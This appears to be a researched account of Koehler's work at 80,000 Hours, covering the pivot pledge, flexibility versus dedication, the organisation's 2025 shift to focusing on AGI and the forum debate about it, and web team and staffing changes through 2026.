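In September 2026 the article still described the leading companies "as of summer 2024". 80,000 Hours had added OpenAI's legal fight over nonprofit control and updated the names of some institutions, but had not changed the argument. Parts of the article were out of date. It still said that companies might build powerful general AI "in the next few decades", while elsewhere the site argued that AGI could arrive by 2030. A shorter timeline would leave less time to use experience gained at a company and make each month of acceleration more harmful.

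### Commitment and changing one's mind

People who follow the advice on AI companies have to stay ready to resign, which is hard. Koehler (2023) proposed a "pivot pledge" to help with this in *Half baked idea*, a forum post of 15 August. People who signed would promise to stay prepared to change jobs or careers if an excellent chance to do good came up, and whoever ran the scheme would hold them to it and offer support. The post started from Karnofsky's advice to people who weren't ready to change careers yet. Koehler presented the pledge as a personal idea, not an 80,000 Hours project, and hoped somebody else would set it up.

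For being ready to leave, the earlier version of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?* recommends enough savings to last six to twelve months and regular checks on whether you still could. Willingness to leave is harder to verify than savings, and a pledge could do little if someone had quietly stopped meaning it.

Koehler took up the wider problem later that year in a talk at EA Global in Boston, *Flexibility and dedication*, and posted the text in January 2024. Koehler defined flexibility as the ability to work out which opportunities are best and switch to them, and dedication as anything that gets more done but makes it harder to change direction, including specialising, expanding a project or deciding not to reopen a question. For example, a group that sets out to protect seed banks against an agricultural disaster may need years of planning and specialised staff,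 which it can't easily turn to something else.

Koehler faced the same choice in hiring. A writer who knows one subject deeply can produce work that a team of generalists can't, but a generalist can fill in when plans change. Koehler suspected that this tension also explains some of the unease in EA about deferring to others. Deference saves time, but if everyone relies on one person's judgement, nobody else can tell when that person is wrong.

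They advised people to be most flexible where they are least certain. Suppose a specialist does 10 units of good if they chose the right problem and none otherwise, while a generalist does 6 either way. Specialising is better only for someone more than 60% sure they have chosen the right problem. A person can be dedicated in one respect and flexible in another, for example by committing to software engineering while staying open about where to do it. A movement can also divide the work, with some people building projects and others watching for better ones. A commenter pointed out that mathematicians already study this trade-off, which they call explore and exploit, and that EA could use their results to decide how much to invest in each.

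Critics on the forum doubted that 80,000 Hours was really neutral between causes, given how much it had invested in AI. Koehler replied that it does revise its rankings and tries to stay open to changing its mind. Koehler also mentioned wanting to think more about whether the organization was set up to make a change as large as demoting AI if it found good reasons to.

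## The shift to AI and Koehler's role in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, 80,000 Hours announced on the EA Forum that it would focus much more on AI, putting its "proactive effort" into helping people make the transition to AGI go well. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Older articles and podcast episodes would stay online. The version of the post on the organisation's own site, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), dates from April.

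The organisation's ranking of problems stayed the same, with AI at the top as it had been since 2016. But it now expected to publish no new articles unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future, and to do little or no research into careers in other fields. Its main reason was that companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, before governments had settled the rules for it.

One weak piece of evidence the post cited for that date was a forecast on Metaculus, a website where people predict events. In the comments under the announcement by 80,000 Hours, a reader called David objected that an AI could meet the forecast question's definition of AGI by passing a few tests, including assembling a model car, and still be unable to replace a human worker. Bowerman, the chief executive, agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy. He had included it to show how far expectations had moved. According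 to a colleague, the forecast had gone from about 2057 to 2030 in three years.

The website team faced a harder choice than some other programmes because a writer who spends a month on malaria has less time to write about AI. The job board can list a job in global health without dropping one in AI safety.

Koehler reviewed the announcement before it went out, mainly to make it clear and short. This was part of Koehler's job because 80,000 Hours had no dedicated communications staff. The first comments arrived at midnight in Britain. Most colleagues were asleep, and Koehler started replying shortly before boarding a plane. Koehler's own argument for the change was that the website did not reflect the possibility that AGI would come soon, or the variety of dangers AI might bring, even though 80,000 Hours presented the site as giving readers the key facts for a high-impact career. Koehler thought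 fixing this would take all of the small team's capacity for new writing.

### Complaints about the announcement

Nick Laing, a forum user, called the post tone deaf. The post said in general terms that the change had downsides, but did not mention that people working on global health or animal welfare might feel abandoned, or that fewer newcomers might find their way into EA. Koehler accepted criticism along these lines and wished they had done more to show how much thought the staff had given to the trade-offs, but still supported the decision.

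Another forum user complained that 80,000 Hours had neither consulted the community nor warned it. A warning would have given other careers advisers, such as Probably Good, time to prepare for the extra demand. Koehler does not seem to have answered this complaint. Others preferred the bluntness, since the organisation had leaned towards AI for years and readers could now see where its advice would lead. Their point answers a charge of concealment well, but it doesn't help anyone who had relied on the old service. An organiser at the University of Chicago said their group would probably stop sending students to 80,000 Hours for advice and did not yet know where to send them instead.

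### The brand

Some critics of the brand thought a general careers site that steered everyone towards AI would mislead people, and one called it "a bit of a bait and switch". Romain, who had managed the French translation of the career guide, feared instead that an AI brand would drive people away. He had found EA through 80,000 Hours while looking for ways to do good, and by the previous year he was giving more to AI than to any other cause, but he thought he would have skipped a site about AI careers.

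Koehler told Romain that the organisation planned to keep its general brand but make its views on AI much more prominent, and to test different wordings on readers. They described the brand as "cause-neutral (& cause-opinionated)". Cause-neutral means willing to support whichever cause the evidence favours, so a cause-neutral organisation can still work almost entirely on AI. But a student looking for careers advice is likely to take "neutral" to mean that the adviser has no favourite cause.

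A separate website for AI would have addressed both fears. Koehler told a commenter, Håkon, that 80,000 Hours was still considering one, and suggested the name "10,000 Hours?". At 2,000 working hours a year, that is five years, roughly the time left until 2030. They leaned weakly against it because a new site would need time to build an audience. Håkon also asked what would happen to the organisation's reputation if AI stalled. Koehler agreed that it might suffer, but said that a world where AI stalled would probably be better, and that they would still feel good about having been open about an uncertain view.

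### Whether the analysis was finished

In a forum post, a critic called Matt argued that 80,000 Hours had given up its central task of comparing ways of doing good, and was now in effect treating the question as settled in favour of AI. Koehler shared several of his worries about the movement but thought he had misread the change. Koehler argued that nobody can aim directly at "the most good", so every organisation pursues something more concrete instead. 80,000 Hours used to pursue career changes in general and now pursued careers that help AGI go well, but in both cases it was trying to find the best way to do the most good.

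Koehler also pointed out that "AI" leaves much undecided. Bowerman had recently spent several weeks considering which dangers most needed more people working on them. The candidates included people using AI to seize power, AI systems with goals their makers never intended, and the mistreatment of digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences). Staff argued about how much more important the top candidate was than the bottom one, and whether society had to settle the rights of AI systems before those systems became very powerful.

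This shows that the analysis continued within AI. It is a weaker answer to Matt's point about comparing AI with everything else, since an organisation that stops researching other careers will be slow to notice if one of them becomes a better choice. 80,000 Hours said it would look for signs that the strategy was failing but would set a fairly high bar for changing course. Matt replied that what mattered was whether an organisation put its method or its conclusion first, and he doubted that even Koehler, whom he greatly admired, could do both.

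A commenter called zdgroff, who worked on AI full-time, raised the related objection that putting AI first may depend on fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh a large and certain one. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving a quadrillion future lives is worth a million lives on average, so a fanatic would prefer it to saving 100,000 people for certain. Koehler did not think the case for AI needed this kind of reasoning. zdgroff agreed with Koehler that AI was probably the most pressing problem, but thought this was too uncertain for an organisation with a general audience to put nearly everything into AI.

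Koehler has since been asked on the forum whether far-future effects matter most in deciding what we ought to do, and put their agreement at 70%. They called it "insanely hard" to know what will affect the far future, and suggested asking instead which actions would leave the world doing well in 100 years. This nearer target partly addresses the worry about feedback that Koehler raised with Todd in 2020.

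### Pausing AI

Geoffrey Miller objected to the phrase "helping the transition to AGI go well" because he thought no safe transition was available. A safe transition would require researchers to make AI systems reliably do what people want, countries to agree on and enforce safety treaties in time, and people to flourish afterwards. He saw no good argument that any of this would happen, and concluded that 80,000 Hours should campaign to shut down AGI development. He also accused it of giving AI companies "ethical window-dressing" by encouraging young people to work for them, a charge that Koehler's reply did not address.

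Koehler guessed that a pause, even a long one, would be good if everyone could be made to observe it, and said that working out how to achieve one was within the new strategy. But Koehler disagreed with Miller about the odds. They thought the technical problem had a reasonable, though far from guaranteed, chance of being solved, and that success might not require global treaties but would probably require other kinds of regulation. They were more pessimistic than Miller about persuading the whole world to give up such a profitable technology.

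The value of campaigning for a pause depends a good deal on how likely disaster is without one. Suppose a campaign adds one percentage point to the chance of a worldwide pause, and that a pause would remove the danger. Someone who thinks catastrophe is otherwise 90% likely would expect the campaign to cut the risk by 0.9 points, while someone who puts it at 10% would expect a cut of only 0.1 points, and other work may easily do better than that. Miller and Koehler could therefore agree about how much a campaign would raise the chance of a pause and still disagree about whether to run it.

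### The effect on the movement

Koehler guessed that the change would at least slightly reduce the number of people who get involved in EA through 80,000 Hours. Koehler had also abandoned an update to the site's problem profile on building the movement. (A problem profile is an article that assesses how pressing a problem is and how to work on it.) But the site would keep its links to the EA Forum and continue teaching EA ideas, and Koehler hoped the new message would attract older readers and people already interested in AI.

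In a later comment, Koehler rejects the idea that EA is dying. They think it went through a "fallow period" after FTX collapsed and has since recovered, and that long-standing members spend less time on the forum but still work on and donate to important causes. Koehler grants that people who expect AGI soon feel they have less time for open-ended debate. Koehler thinks it is reasonable to be sad about that, but adds that EA was always meant to lead to action.

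### Three aims for one website

An internal strategy document for the web programme sets out three changes the site should ideally produce in a reader. Koehler lists them as awareness of what AI could do, an "EA mindset", and a better career position. "EA mindset", which Koehler says is only a nickname, means a focus on impact, using ideas such as impartiality and thinking on the margin. A fourth change, "tactical sophistication about AI", was also under consideration.

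The site has to serve these aims in the same few minutes of a reader's attention. A homepage that opens with the urgency of AI may lose people who came for careers advice, and one that opens with moral reasoning may lose people worried about AI who want to know what to do. A page that goes straight to job listings may send people into work they have not thought about. Koehler expected the site to become more complicated as a result, and some readers to leave.

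Koehler accepted this drawback because they feared that people would take any job with "AI safety" in the title without asking whether it helped. Suppose 1,000 people visit the site and each aim loses half of those who remain. A site with one aim would succeed with 500 people, and a site with all three would succeed with 125. The longer route is better only if those 125 each do more than four times as much good as the 500 would. That is possible, since careers differ enormously in impact and a badly chosen job at an AI company could do harm, but it would be hard for a website to achieve.

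### What the web team did next

By mid-2025 the team had opened a section of the site about AI, which included an article on the case for expecting AGI by 2030. According to its review of the period, 80,000 Hours also published problem profiles on using AI to seize power, catastrophic misuse of AI, and gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people slowly lose control of society as AI takes over their roles. The team added these subjects to its list of the world's most pressing problems and removed the category of "meta" problems, which had made the list harder to follow.

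In the second half of the year, the web team hired three writer-researchers and a content associate, launched a podcast feed of articles read aloud, and worked on a new visual design. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, six of the organisation's 50 staff were on the web team. The team also helped Todd write a new edition of the career guide, which Penguin Random House was due to publish in late May 2026. It has two new chapters on AI, one about the job market and one about why AI is the most pressing issue. 80,000 Hours went ahead with the guide despite its change of strategy, partly because the guide was nearly finished and had a publisher, and partly because the organisation thought it would reach new readers and teach them to think about impact.

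The site had 6.6 million visits in 2024, but a May 2026 job advert from 80,000 Hours gives a figure of 3.5 million a year, about the same as in 2020. The half-year update attributes the fall mainly to lower spending on marketing, which 80,000 Hours had planned to cut from about $3 million a year to $1 million. This is plausible, since advertising had contributed to the earlier growth. But the cut came in the same year as the shift to AI, so the totals can't show how many readers left because they weren't interested in AI.

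The newsletter had 562,535 subscribers at the end of 2024, but the advert gives the number as 500,000. The difference may be mostly rounding, because the half-year update reports slower subscriber growth but no decline. Meanwhile, much of the organisation's audience had moved to video. By May 2026, one film about superintelligence had more than ten million views.

### The 2026 hiring round

That month Koehler coordinated a forum post advertising eight jobs in advising, operations, video and the web team, with full-time salaries from $90,000 to $253,000. A language model wrote the first draft from the job adverts, and the hiring managers edited it. The web team wanted a product manager, who would probably start with projects including a site redesign and a new career quiz. People had complained about the old quiz in 2019.

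A commenter called Tristan asked why 80,000 Hours had only 50 staff after 15 years. Koehler replied that not growing sooner was probably a mistake, and that the organisation had taken its belief in hiring slowly and setting a high bar somewhat too far. Koehler added that the repeated changes of chief executive had not helped, and that hiring takes a lot of senior staff's time.

Koehler did not coordinate the next hiring round, in August. De Santis advertised jobs on the headhunting and podcast teams, but none on the web team, in *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*. This is weak evidence about Koehler's position, since De Santis works in recruiting and 80,000 Hours had been setting up a dedicated recruiting team.

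### Koehler's present role

The latest firm evidence of Koehler's title is from spring 2026, when an April copy of the staff page and the May advert both listed them as web programme director. The effectivealtruism.org profile gives the same title but is undated.

The copy of the staff page archived on 24 November 2026 does not list Koehler or anyone with the title of web programme director. Web searches found no announcement that Koehler had left, no named successor and no new job. A copy of their forum profile from 4 November doesn't mention a change of job either.

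The staff page is not reliable enough to show that Koehler has left. It also omits Sarah Cheng, who used to run the EA Forum and announced on 27 July, in *Moving on from the EA Forum* (Cheng, 2026), that she had joined 80,000 Hours as a product engineer. The date of the stored copy is also doubtful, because one version under that date lists De Santis as a recruiting associate and another lists her as a recruiting specialist. Koehler may still direct the web programme, but no public source later than May confirms it.
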